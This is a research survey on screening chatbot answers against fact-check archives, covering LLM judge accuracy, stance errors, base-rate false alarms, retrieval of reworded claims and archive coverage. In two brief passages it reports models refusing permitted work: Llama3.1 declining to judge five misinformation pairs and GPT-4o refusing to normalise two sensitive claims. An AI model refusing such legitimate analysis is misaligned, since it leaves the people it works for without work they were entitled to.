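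| Model and instruction | Macro F1 | Relevant pairs missed | Irrelevant pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ 104B, description | 0.83 / 0.79 | 15% / 32% | 89% / 94% |
| Mistral Large 123B, examples | 0.82 / 0.81 | 19% / 18% | 89% / 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, examples | 0.82 / 0.78 | 15% / 12% | 87% / 88% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, description | 0.66 / 0.61 | 2% / 1% | 62% / 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, step by step | 0.81 / 0.75 | 26% / 30% | 90% / 90% |
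| Llama3.1 70B, examples | 0.61 / 0.61 | 79% / 80% | 97% / 98% |

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, Qwen2.5 72B missed hardly any relevant pairs but accepted more than a third of the irrelevant ones. Adding examples made it much stricter. Macro F1 averaged about 4.5 points lower when the claim and the fact-check were in different languages than when they were in the same one, and Command R+ missed twice as many relevant pairs. Machine translation into English helped most models slightly and some greatly. When the prompt included examples, translation raised Llama3.1 70B's macro F1 from 0.61 to 0.77 over the whole dataset.

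Mistral Large with examples missed 19% of relevant pairs overall and rejected 91% of irrelevant ones. At those rates, only about 63% of the pairs it accepted would be relevant.

A model's confidence could in principle provide finer control. Vykopal and colleagues took the probability each model gave to "yes" and looked for the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The best cut-offs ranged from 0.00 to 1.00, depending on the model and the instruction. The larger models especially often put nearly all the probability on one answer, which leaves little to adjust. Adjusting the cut-off still helped in some cases. Mistral Large with a description improved from 0.73 to 0.84 when a "yes" counted only at a probability that rounds to 1.00. But Youden's index gives a percentage point of missed matches the same weight as a percentage point of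 false alarms, which is a poor rule for screening text that is mostly harmless.

### Newer models and the language of the instructions

*Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias* repeated the AMC-16K test with models from the Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. Qwen3 14B, reasoning step by step, reached a macro F1 of 0.85 within a language and 0.78 across languages. It slightly beat the best of the earlier models, which are many times its size, within a language, but did not match Mistral Large across languages.

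The earlier tests gave all instructions in English. This one also gave them in each language of the dataset, and the effect depended on the model. When the post and claim shared a language and the instructions were a bare question in that language, Qwen3 14B lost 9.2 points. Gemma3 27B gained in every same-language setting, by up to 10.9 points, though the largest gain started from a weak score of 0.56. When the instructions included solved examples, the average change was only about one point. So English instructions are a reasonable default for a multilingual screen, as long as they explain the task.

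Neither study tested closed models. Vykopal and colleagues left them out because their study needed access to the probabilities. Today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is hard to tell how many fewer from a dataset whose annotators agreed only moderately well.

Models score much higher on easier data. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) had one language model write the instructions and another apply them. With instructions from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.969 on 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs, but it never exceeded 0.71 on AMC-16K. Better instructions may explain part of the gap, but the test pairs also differ. Half of the pairs in the balanced set match, whereas AMC-16K, like the data a screening system faces, consists mostly of wrong candidates that a search engine ranked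 highly.

### Same topic, different claim

Vykopal and colleagues read 420 wrong decisions from runs in which the models explained their reasoning. In about 65% of them, the model accepted a claim merely because it shared a topic with the post. This error was especially common when the topic was COVID-19 or vaccination, and when both texts attributed a statement to the same person.

One post claimed that 75 residents of a retirement home in Graz had been vaccinated and nine were still alive. The candidate claim was that 70% of people in hospital with COVID-19 were fully vaccinated. Llama3.1 70B correctly distinguished deaths in a single home from hospital patients, but then answered "yes" because both texts questioned whether the vaccine worked.

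The fact-check on hospital patients does not cover what happened in Graz, so a screen that applied it would flag the post for the wrong reason, even if the post was false. The consequences are worse when the text is accurate. A careful chatbot answer about vaccine side effects shares its topic with dozens of debunked claims, so false alarms would probably be most common on the subjects where people most need reliable answers.

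Other errors had simpler causes. Some posts referred to a picture the model had no access to. In about 7% of the sample, the reasoning contradicted the answer. Llama3.1 also declined to judge five pairs because of their content, in one case replying that it could not generate hate speech. A screening system needs a model that can process misinformation without refusing, and a rule for handling pairs that get no answer.

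### Asserted or denied

A good search returns the same fact-check for "Onion water cures gout" and "Onion water does not cure gout" because both are about the same thing. This is the stance problem. It hardly matters to a fact-checker, because the article is useful either way, but a screen that ignored it would flag a chatbot's correction of a myth as misinformation.

The usual definition of a match, that one fact-check can serve both texts, makes the problem worse. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga explain that it includes claims that contradict each other. Their data includes a pair about the series "Friends". One claim is that it would stay on Netflix throughout 2019, and the other is that it would leave at the end of 2018. The correct label is "match". Their models sometimes answered "no match", giving the inconsistency between the statements as the reason, and this counted as an error. But a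 screen needs to separate contradictory claims, because someone who states one has not repeated the other.

Rebuttals are common among retrieved texts. In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi and Ferrara (2026) used BM25 to retrieve 100 tweets for each of 15,374 false claims about COVID-19. A classifier then labelled each tweet as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. Of the 264,737 tweets labelled as supporting or opposing a claim, 68,815 (26%) opposed it. If a screen flagged all of these tweets, about one in four flagged tweets would be a rebuttal. The share is approximate because the classifier makes mistakes. Its F1 on test data was 0.78 for support and 0.75 for opposition. The share of rebuttals may well be higher among chatbot answers, since people often ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true.

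Tone is a poor guide to whether a text supports or opposes a false claim, so the text itself has to be read. Choi and Ferrara found that tweets opposing false claims were slightly angrier and sadder than those supporting them, so a filter for emotional language would tend to remove corrections. A model that used only tone, other surface features and account data told the two groups apart 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

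A judge can handle stance if it can answer that the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. It should also read the original passage, because claim normalisation may remove a denial before the search begins. For example, it may reduce "Many people believe that onion water cures gout, but no study supports this" to "onion water cures gout". The shortened version is fine for searching.

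AMC-16K hardly tests any of this. Its posts come from MultiClaim, which consists largely of posts that fact-checkers had criticised, so most presumably assert the claim.

### What the judge has to check

Topic and stance are not the only ways in which a fact-check can fail to apply. Suppose an archive holds an invented record, "Tap water in Lyon is unsafe to drink", with the verdict False and the date March 2024. A screen should flag none of these answers:

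| Check | An answer that fails it |
|---|---|
| Is it the same claim? | "Tap water in Lyon tastes of chlorine." |
| Is it about the same place and time? | "Tap water in Lille is unsafe to drink." |
| Does the answer assert the claim? | "There is no evidence that tap water in Lyon is unsafe." |
| Is the verdict still valid? | "Tap water in Lyon is unsafe to drink", written during a contamination in 2026. |

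Checking whether a text and a fact-checked claim refer to the same time often requires information that the text lacks. In one AMC-16K pair, the post contains only the words "A message from a month ago" and the name of a website, and the candidate claim is that a photo of Dutch protests is current. Command R+ accepted the pair despite writing that the two referred to different times. A chatbot's answer at least has a known date, which the screen can pass to the judge along with the date of the fact-check.

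Unlike the others, the last check requires the judge to know what has happened since the fact-check appeared. Comparing the two texts cannot show this, so the judge may need to search for new evidence. A simpler option is to let verdicts on changeable matters, such as infection rates or laws, expire after a set time, while a verdict on an old photograph can stand indefinitely.

Whether a fact-check applies also depends on its verdict. Archives include some claims that fact-checkers found true, and an answer that denies one of these is false. Middle grades such as "missing context" are harder to handle, because an answer may repeat the claim and also supply the missing context. AMC-16K measures only relevance, so a judge with a perfect score on it would still have to make several of these decisions.

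### When false claims are rare

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if few of the texts it reads repeat a debunked claim. In a made-up example, 10 of 1,000 chatbot answers repeat such a claim, and a screen flags 86% of these and 2% of the others. It therefore flags 8.6 of the 10 answers that repeat a debunked claim and 19.8 of the other 990, so only about 30% of its flags are correct.

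In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that repeat a debunked claim, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

With the same $d$ and $f$, the result depends heavily on $\pi$:

| Answers that repeat a debunked claim | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

The same screen could therefore work well on an account known for spreading rumours and badly on a general chatbot.

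Long answers increase the risk of false alarms. If an answer contains ten harmless claims, the screen checks each one separately, and each check has a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The screen would flag 181 of the 990 good answers. If it still caught 8.6 of the bad ones, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. For nine flags in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% per answer, or 0.01% per claim.

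A screen also has to check each claim against several candidate fact-checks. In the same-language half of AMC-16K, Mistral Large with examples wrongly accepted 11% of irrelevant pairs. If it judged ten irrelevant candidates for a claim and its errors were independent, it would accept at least one 69% of the time. The true figure for chatbot answers is surely lower, because errors for the same claim tend to be correlated and because AMC-16K posts deal with much-debunked subjects, whereas candidates for a soup recipe should be easy to reject. But neither AMC-16K study measured the false-alarm rate on ordinary text, which mostly determines how useful a screen is.

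### Blocking, labelling or asking a person

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks the answer, the first screen above withholds 19.8 good answers for every 8.6 bad ones. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a bad answer is more than 2.3 times the harm of withholding a good one. With ten claims per answer, that threshold rises to 21 times. Some of the withheld answers would be rebuttals, so a user who asked whether a rumour was true might get no reply. Blocking should therefore use a strict judge and be reserved for claims that could cause serious harm, such as those promoting a dangerous cure.

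A wrongly applied label does less harm, especially if it shows the fact-check without declaring the answer false. If an answer rebuts the onion cure, a link to the article on onion water simply serves as a source. Under the Graz post, the article on hospital patients would be irrelevant but not very harmful. But *Towards a New Science of Disinformation* (2022) describes another drawback of labels, the implied truth effect, in which readers take posts without a warning to be more accurate when other posts carry one. That finding is about social media, and chatbot users may react differently. If they react the same way, labeling some false claims would make any that are missing from the archive seem somewhat more credible.

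A person can make all the checks in the table above, including whether the verdict still holds. But a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, so human review would usually come too late. It is better suited to finding false claims that a model repeats often and to removing archive entries that cause false alarms.

It also takes a lot of labor. At the rates of the first example, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 28,400 flags a day. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, a 2025 paper, cites a 2021 estimate that fact-checkers worldwide complete about 110,000 fact-checks a year, so the service would produce more flags than that in four days. Checking a flag takes much less work than researching a claim, but at one minute per flag it would still occupy about 60 people working eight hours a day, and they would spend around 70% of that time on false alarms.

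## Experiments with reworded and altered claims

Debunked claims often reappear reworded, translated, or with a different name or number. The best embedding models find the old fact-check for most reworded versions in English. They can do much worse when all the names change, and they barely distinguish between different numbers. Changing a name or number can also create a new claim, which the old verdict does not settle.

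### Six kinds of edit

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, took tweets with known fact-checks, edited them in ways that fact-checkers see on social media, and measured how much worse the search became. They used six kinds of edit:

| Edit | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| Casing | standard capitalisation, or everything in capitals |
| Typos | few or many misspellings, abbreviations and slang words |
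| Negation | one ("Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu") or two ("It is not true that Covid-19 is not as deadly...") |
| Entity replacement | one name or all names, such as a nickname for a politician, or Oxford for Harvard as the source of a study |
| Language-model rewrite | the rewrite with the fewest changes, or the one with the most |
| Dialect | African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois |

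OpenAI's GPT-4o made all the edits except the casing changes. As the "perturber", it took a tweet and the matching fact-check and wrote five new versions of the tweet. As the "verifier", it kept a version only if the fact-check still applied, the main claim was the same and the text read like a real post. Three of the researchers checked 60 versions by hand. They found that all the versions the verifier had accepted were valid, but that it had accepted only 56% of the valid ones.

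The tweets came from two collections. CheckThat22 has 202 test tweets to match against 14,231 short fact-checked claims, and FactCheckTweet has 537 tweets to match against 59,951 full fact-check articles. The team compared twelve search methods: BM25, nine ready-made embedding models, and fine-tuned versions of two of them. Two of the ready-made models, NV-Embed-v2 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, derive from a language model with seven billion parameters. The other seven are at least twenty times smaller. The team also tried seven rerankers and chose bge-reranker-v2-gemma, which was almost as good as GPT-4o and much cheaper to run. It reordered the first 50 results.

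The score is MAP@20, the mean average precision over the first 20 results. The table shows how many points (hundredths) it changed before reranking, for the heavier version of each edit. The small model is the widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet).

| Edit | mpnet, CheckThat22 | NV-Embed-v2, CheckThat22 | mpnet, FactCheckTweet | NV-Embed-v2, FactCheckTweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
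| Many typos | −8.4 | 0.0 | −11.2 | −3.0 |
| Double negation | −4.2 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| All names replaced | −9.8 | −0.3 | −3.7 | −13.0 |
| Heavy rewrite | +1.8 | −0.2 | −9.2 | −2.6 |
| Jamaican Patois | −7.5 | −0.2 | −8.6 | −3.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −8.5 | −0.9 | −8.6 | −3.4 |

With one exception, NV-Embed-v2 lost little. Some of the other models had weaknesses that are easy to avoid. For example, all-distilroberta-v1 is case-sensitive and lost 35 points on CheckThat22 when the tweets were all in capitals. Converting every text to lower case before the search would prevent this. BM25 lost about 15 points on the same set when the tweets had typos, because a misspelt word no longer matches the correct one. Reranking recovered part of the losses, reducing mpnet's loss from typos on CheckThat22 from 8.4 to 4.7 points.

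Negation had the most uneven effects. Adding a single "not" lowered sentence-t5-large's score on CheckThat22 by 27 points, probably because the model was trained to separate contradictory sentences. Missing a denial matters little for a screen, but a double negation restores the original meaning, so the screen still needs to catch it. After reranking, double negation lowered every system's score on CheckThat22 by 5 to 12 points, and NV-Embed-v2 did worse with the reranker than without it. On FactCheckTweet, nearly all systems improved, perhaps because fact-checking articles often contain phrases such as "it is not true that".

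### Rewrites by a language model

In this experiment, rewording false claims with a language model did little to hide them from the search. On CheckThat22, the heavy rewrites changed scores by −1.7 to +5.3 points before reranking, and seven of the twelve search methods improved. Magomere and colleagues explain this by comparing the rewrites to query rewriting, a standard way to improve a search. The model replaces slang and sentence fragments with standard English, which is closer to the style of a fact-check.

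The results were less favourable on FactCheckTweet, where the heavy rewrites lowered the scores of ten of the twelve methods before reranking. The small mpnet model lost 6 points with light rewrites and 9 with heavy ones. Reranking recovered most of these losses, and no system then scored more than 2.5 points below its result for the original tweets.

The good results may also be partly due to GPT-4o borrowing wording from the fact-check, which it was given when it rewrote the tweet. A chatbot that repeats a rumour usually has no such text to borrow from. The gains are also small. On the 185 tweets with a valid heavy rewrite, a gain of 1.8 points is equivalent to about three fact-checks moving from outside the top 20 to first place. The results are good evidence that ordinary rewording does not stop a strong search system from finding the right fact-check, but only weak evidence that it helps.

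The edits were also meant to be natural, not to hide the claim from the search, and the verifier discarded texts that looked odd. *SUCEA* (2025) deals with a harder case, claims that people wrote to fool retrieval systems and that share few words with the evidence about them. Its method splits such a claim into parts and runs a first search. A language model then uses the results to rewrite each part more plainly for a second search. A screen could do the same when its first search finds nothing close.

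### Changed names and unfamiliar claims

Replacing all names on FactCheckTweet was the only edit that badly affected NV-Embed-v2, lowering its score by 13 points before reranking and 12 points after. BM25 lost 19 points at both stages. On CheckThat22, the same kind of edit barely lowered NV-Embed-v2's score. The researchers suspect that changed names matter more when the target is a long article than when it is a single sentence. If so, a screen should search the short claim in each record as well as the article.

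This result comes from a small sample. Only 164 of the 537 FactCheckTweet tweets produced an acceptable version with all names replaced, compared with 371 for the heavy rewrites. The verifier was too strict in general, but that alone would not explain the difference. Replacing every name in a claim usually produces a different claim, which the verifier was meant to reject. The remaining tweets are the unusual cases in which all the names can change and the fact-check still applies.

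Unfamiliar claims caused a much larger drop in performance than any edit. The team also tested 721 messages from Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers running WhatsApp tiplines, where people send in messages to be checked. NV-Embed-v2 had a MAP@20 of 0.64 on these messages, compared with about 0.97 on the unedited CheckThat22 tweets. Its first result was correct for only 55% of the Meedan messages, even though the archive held 1,261 fact-checks, a small number that should have made the search easier.

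The messages are longer than the tweets (150 words on average, compared with 42), come from a different platform and period, and cover different topics. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The team did not train NV-Embed-v2 on CheckThat22, so its drop cannot be a side effect of their fine-tuning. Chatbot answers are also long and differ from tweets in style, so 0.64 is probably a better guide than 0.97 to how well a screen would find fact-checks for them.

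### Normalisation, fine-tuning and distillation

Magomere and colleagues tried three ways to make the small mpnet model more robust. The first, claim normalisation, used GPT-4o to rewrite each text as one plain claim before the search. The second, fine-tuning, trained the model on 1,195 tweets paired with their fact-checks, using similar but non-matching fact-checks as wrong answers. The third, distillation, used the teacher-student training that Kazemi and colleagues had used for translations, with edited tweets in place of the translations. Distillation needed about 71,000 pairs of original and edited tweets, but GPT-4o could produce the edits cheaply, and nobody had to label new fact-checks.

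The table shows MAP@20 before reranking. In the middle columns, the first figure is for the unedited tweets and the second for the edited ones.

| Method | Typos | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin | New claims (Meedan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet alone | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.53 |
| with distillation | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.54 |
| with fine-tuning | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.60 |
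| with normalisation | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.58 |
| with fine-tuning and normalisation | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.62 |
| NV-Embed-v2 alone | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores for both edited and unedited tweets, but the loss from typos grew from 8 to 13 points. Normalisation hardly changed the scores for unedited tweets but removed nearly all of the loss from editing. Together, the two methods brought mpnet close to NV-Embed-v2 on new claims, although NV-Embed-v2 has more than sixty times as many parameters. Normalisation requires a call to a language model for every text, which offsets some of the computation saved by using the smaller model.

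Normalisation did little for NV-Embed-v2 itself, whose score on new claims rose only from 0.640 to 0.646. The length of the Meedan messages is therefore less likely to have been the main difficulty, since reducing each message to one claim should then have helped more. A single normalised claim may leave out the part that the fact-check addressed, or the matches in this set may be looser. In scientific citation checking, *Understanding before verifying* (2026) found that normalisation helped most when a language model did the retrieval.

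GPT-4o also refused to normalise two claims that contained sensitive political or religious statements. A screen could then search with the original text, so that the claim is still checked.

### Rewording in other languages

All of these experiments used English. For other languages, there is more evidence about normalisation than about the search that follows it. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) reports on a competition in which 18 teams turned social media posts into plain claims. It covered 20 languages, 13 with training data and seven without. The score, METEOR, measures how closely the output matches the claim a fact-checker wrote for the same post.

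One entrant, *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025), trained a model only on English posts and had it answer who, what, where, when, why and how before writing the claim. Its METEOR score was 41.16 out of 100 in English but only 15.21 in Marathi. METEOR scores are hard to compare between languages because they partly depend on how words change their form. A claim can also differ from the fact-checker's wording and still be good for searching. Even so, the large gap suggests that a normaliser trained only on English would be less useful for screening in Marathi. Training data in the target language may not be essential, since the system in *dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025* (Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues, 2025) came first in all seven languages without such data.

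These scores may somewhat overestimate performance on new rumours. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), another entry, found that many posts in the test data closely resembled posts in the training data.

Embedding models can also fail to group variants of a claim in several languages. In one example from *Claim2Vec*, the model BGE-M3 split up versions of a single claim about a video of a giant Arctic moon, while a version of the model fine-tuned on matching claims grouped them together. None of these studies edits a claim and then searches for it in another language. The losses from the two difficulties could well add up, since slang and misspellings also make a text harder to translate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports a similar gap at the next step, as earlier research had not examined how reliable a model's verdicts remain in different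 languages when the evidence is poor.

### When a variant becomes a new claim

Suppose an archive holds this invented claim: "Mayor Berger spent 900,000 euros of city money on her new office." The verdict is False, because the invoices in the article add up to 90,000 euros. Four later texts resemble it:

| Change | New text | Does the old verdict settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Berger blew nearly a million in taxes on doing up her office." | Yes |
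| Translation | "La alcaldesa Berger gastó 900.000 euros municipales en su nuevo despacho." | Yes, if the system reads 900.000 as nine hundred thousand |
| Name | "Mayor Novak spent 900,000 euros of city money on her new office." | No, because the invoices concern Berger |
| Number | "Mayor Berger spent 90,000 euros of city money on her new office." | No, because this is true |

The old verdict still applies if the evidence in the article would lead to the same verdict on the new text. This can be true even when a number or name changes. The invoices would still refute the claim if the new text gave the cost as 800,000 euros, and using a nickname for Berger would not change what is claimed. Replacing "a Harvard study" with "an Oxford study" is a borderline case. An article that refutes the supposed finding covers both versions, but one that shows only that no such Harvard study exists does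 not cover the Oxford version.

A judge therefore needs the article, or at least the passage with the evidence, to assess an altered version of a claim. The figure of 90,000 euros appears only in the article, so a judge given only the short archived claim and the verdict "False" cannot recognise the last text as true.

Annotators for *CommunityFact* (2026) decided whether a Community Note, a correction that users of the platform X attach to a post, addresses a given claim. A note denying that a particular company filing exists addresses a differently worded claim about that filing. A note that France passed several budget measures does not settle a claim that a new law raised income taxes for small businesses. The guidelines also distinguish a statement from a report of it. "The minister said that fuel taxes would not rise" is true if the minister said so, even if the taxes later went up.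 Debunking a prediction therefore does not refute a chatbot's correct report of who made it.

Model-written instructions are often less precise. Some of those that Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tested accepted two statements as a match if they referred to the same event, person or topic, which would let the claim about Novak match. Others rejected statements about different people or outcomes, which would exclude it.

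Similarity scores provide no better boundary. *FACTors* (2025) looked for claims that several organisations had checked, and treated two claims as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.88, the level at which 95% of the pairs in a hand-checked sample were true duplicates. This threshold is reasonable for studying a large archive, where a few errors matter little. In a screen, the dangerous errors are matches between sentences like the two about Berger's office, which differ by a single zero and would almost certainly score very high.

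Claims can also drift from the original in small steps. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) describes how people commonly simplify a conspiracy theory as they pass it on and change it to fit their own attitudes. Each version may be a fair paraphrase of the one before, while the last makes a claim that the original fact-check did not cover. A screen that adds caught variants to its archive should therefore compare new texts with the claim that the fact-checkers judged, not only with the latest variant.

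### Changed numbers

Embedding models handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. NV-Embed-v2 scored 52% on whole numbers up to 999 but did better on some other formats, including decimals such as 0.8 (74%).

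The test used synthetic financial sentences and required the models to interpret "over" and "below", which is harder than detecting that two figures differ. It still suggests that the search will usually find a fact-check even if the number in the claim has changed. The system would probably find the Berger record for either sum, and the judge would have to detect the difference.

Language models are better at this, but not reliable. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) found that some changes to numerical claims reduced the accuracy of leading models by up to 62%. Their follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), gave models the correct evidence with each claim, so they did not have to retrieve it. The researchers altered true claims to make them false. In one example, they changed an unemployment rate of "3.5%" to "six percent", and a model without special training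 still accepted the claim.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 90% of the claims whose number was replaced with a random one, and 86% of those whose number was changed and also switched between digits and words. Its average over all types of change was 74%, in large part because of claims in which hash signs replaced the number. The dataset counts these claims as false and the model rejected only 17% of them, but a claim with its number blanked out is arguably neither true nor false. The 90% may also overstate how well the model detects altered numbers, because it rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims.

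Training on altered claims raised the average of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 63% to 98%. The model also improved in Spanish without any Spanish training data, but it got worse at a related task in which the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes. It judged both versions of the evidence correctly in only 54% of pairs, down from 84% before training. It accepted 24.9 million dollars as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers are roughly equal. Training on both tasks together raised the share of pairs judged correctly to 97%.

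A screen also has to handle debunked claims that become true once someone corrects the number. In Aarnes and Setty's data, every false claim stays false after it is altered, so a model could do well by treating any claim with an altered figure as false. A screen that did this would flag a chatbot for giving the correct cost of Berger's office.

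## What fact-check archives cover, and in which languages

In the best direct test of coverage, fact-checkers had addressed 63 of 135 rumours (47%) about the 2022 American midterm elections. Retrieval benchmarks cannot be used to measure coverage because they contain only posts that somebody has already linked to a fact-check. For example, Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues (2022) built *CrowdChecked* by searching for replies and quote tweets that linked to a Snopes article, which yielded 316,564 tweets. A false tweet on a subject Snopes had not covered would normally be missing from the collection.

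### Counting the rumours that have a fact-check

To measure coverage, researchers need a list of false claims compiled independently of what fact-checkers had covered. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) uses a list of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours that together accounted for 1.8 million Twitter posts. Academic teams recorded the rumours while monitoring social media from September to December 2022.

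Two researchers then searched Google for each rumour, using a short description plus the words "fact check". They accepted a result if it was labelled a fact-check, addressed that rumour, appeared after the rumour began, and came from a source that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check rated unbiased and credible. They found 164 fact-checks for 63 of the rumours, an average of about 2.6 each, and none for the other 72.

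| Rumours | With a fact-check | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 135 | 47% |
| Improbable results (statistical oddities in the vote) | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Suppression (people prevented from voting) | 6 | 32 | 19% |
| Began before the election | 28 | 75 | 37% |
| Began after the election | 35 | 60 | 58% |
| Above-average spread in the first 24 hours | 14 | 26 | 54% |
| Right-leaning | 59 | 113 | 52% |
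| Left-leaning | 4 | 19 | 21% |

Popularity made little difference. Fact-checkers covered 54% of the rumours that spread fastest on their first day and 45% of the rest. The type of claim mattered far more. Wack and colleagues think that fact-checkers prefer claims they can easily disprove. They can check a supposed oddity in the vote count against published results, but it is hard to disprove a voter's claim that she was turned away.

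A screen that relied on these fact-checks would have covered right-leaning rumours more than twice as often as left-leaning ones. There were only 19 left-leaning rumours, too few for a precise percentage. Wack and colleagues found little evidence of political bias after adjusting for the type of claim, but users would still notice the imbalance in the flags without seeing the adjustment that explains it.

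The 47% is probably too low for American election rumours in one respect, because Wack and colleagues excluded fact-checks of similar rumours from earlier elections, some of which a screen could use. For most other subjects and countries it is probably too high, because the United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country, elections get unusual attention, and the list left out rumours that hardly spread. People building a screen would learn more from a similar count for Polish or Thai than from another retrieval benchmark.

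### Most posts come before the fact-check

The median first fact-check appeared four days after the rumour did, and for 32% of the covered rumours it took more than a week. Activity had typically peaked three days before the fact-check came out. By the time of the median fact-check, Twitter users had written 79% of the posts.

Coverage and delay compound each other. Rumours that eventually got a fact-check accounted for 52% of all the posts. If 21% of those posts came after the fact-check, a screen that never made a mistake, running on Twitter at the time, could have caught

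$$0.52\times0.21\approx0.11$$

or about one post in nine. This is a rough figure, because it applies the 79% to all the covered rumours together, and it again ignores fact-checks from earlier elections.

Many rumours keep circulating after their peak. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) showed that people kept sharing images in public WhatsApp groups after fact-checkers in India and Brazil had found them false. For a chatbot, the harm from a delayed fact-check depends on the question. There may be no fact-check yet when someone asks about this morning's explosion, but a four-day delay some years ago makes no difference when someone asks whether onion water cures gout.

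### What fact-checkers leave out

*Fact-check?* (2026) lists the conditions that earlier research identified for a fact-checker to take on a claim: the claim must be checkable and spreading, and evidence and staff time must be available. Fact-checkers also consider the claim's prominence, relevance and potential harm. Full Fact (2025) describes its software as a way for small groups to find and challenge the most harmful claims.

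Fact-check archives consist mostly of false claims. Only 8.0% of the 118,112 English-language claims in *FACTors* have a verdict of true or mostly true. By comparison, when X users chose posts to ask the chatbot Grok about, it rated 51.4% of them true, counting only those it called either true or false. Grok's judgements may be wrong, but the gap is wide enough to show how much fact-checkers' selection of claims shapes an archive. Because archives contain so few true claims, they can rarely confirm that a sentence is accurate. A sentence with no match may be accurate, or it may be a falsehood that no fact-checker thought worth checking.

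Fact-checkers don't agree on what is worth checking either. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a set of 880 sentences from the 2016 American presidential debates, with a record of which sentences each of nine fact-checking sources picked. Only one sentence was picked by all nine sources, and 12 were picked by seven. Pooling several organisations' work should therefore increase coverage considerably, at least for material that all of them watch.

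Pooling archives helps less with subjects that none of them cover. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) found that six American and Indian organisations concentrated on the same few heads of state and prominent leaders. Erica Ryan of the Duke Reporters' Lab has written about 29 American "fact deserts", states where politicians' statements get little scrutiny. A false statement about a village school or a small company is even less likely to have been fact-checked, unless it goes viral.

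Private messages are another gap. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites research that found misinformation on WhatsApp during India's 2019 elections that did not appear on Twitter. Fact-checkers can't search private chats, so they depend on what people forward to tiplines. In Kazemi and colleagues' data, the 2019 tipline received 37,823 different texts. Users who forward a message get an existing fact-check if there is one, and can otherwise ask for a new one.

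*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) compared tipline messages from the same election with messages from public WhatsApp groups. Of 257 clusters of similar tipline messages that contained a checkable claim, 93% matched at least one message from the public groups. Texts shared more often in those groups were also more likely to reach the tipline, so tiplines seem to be a good way to find what is popular on WhatsApp. But the 93% is the share of tipline topics that also circulated in public groups, so it doesn't show how many circulating falsehoods received a fact-check. The researchers also could not see truly private chats.

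Gaps like these are easy to overlook because a search can still return results about other claims. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) gives the example of searching Google's fact-check tool for the claim that Queen Elizabeth II had caught the coronavirus. If no fact-checker has examined that claim, the tool may instead return a verdict on the claim that she died because of the COVID-19 vaccine. Counting every search that returns a result therefore overestimates coverage.

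### Archive size by language

The supply of fact-checks is very uneven across languages. In the 2025 retrieval competition, the English pool held 145,287 claims, more than the other nine pools combined, while the Thai pool held only 583.

These numbers indicate coverage only roughly. The Malay pool shrank from 8,424 claims in the training data to 686 in the final test, and Peng and colleagues give no reason. Malay rumours continued to spread, so the change must come from how the organisers collected or sorted the data. The English pool includes many fact-checks of posts in Hindi and other Asian languages. Repeat fact-checks of the same claim by different organisations also enlarge a pool without adding to its coverage.

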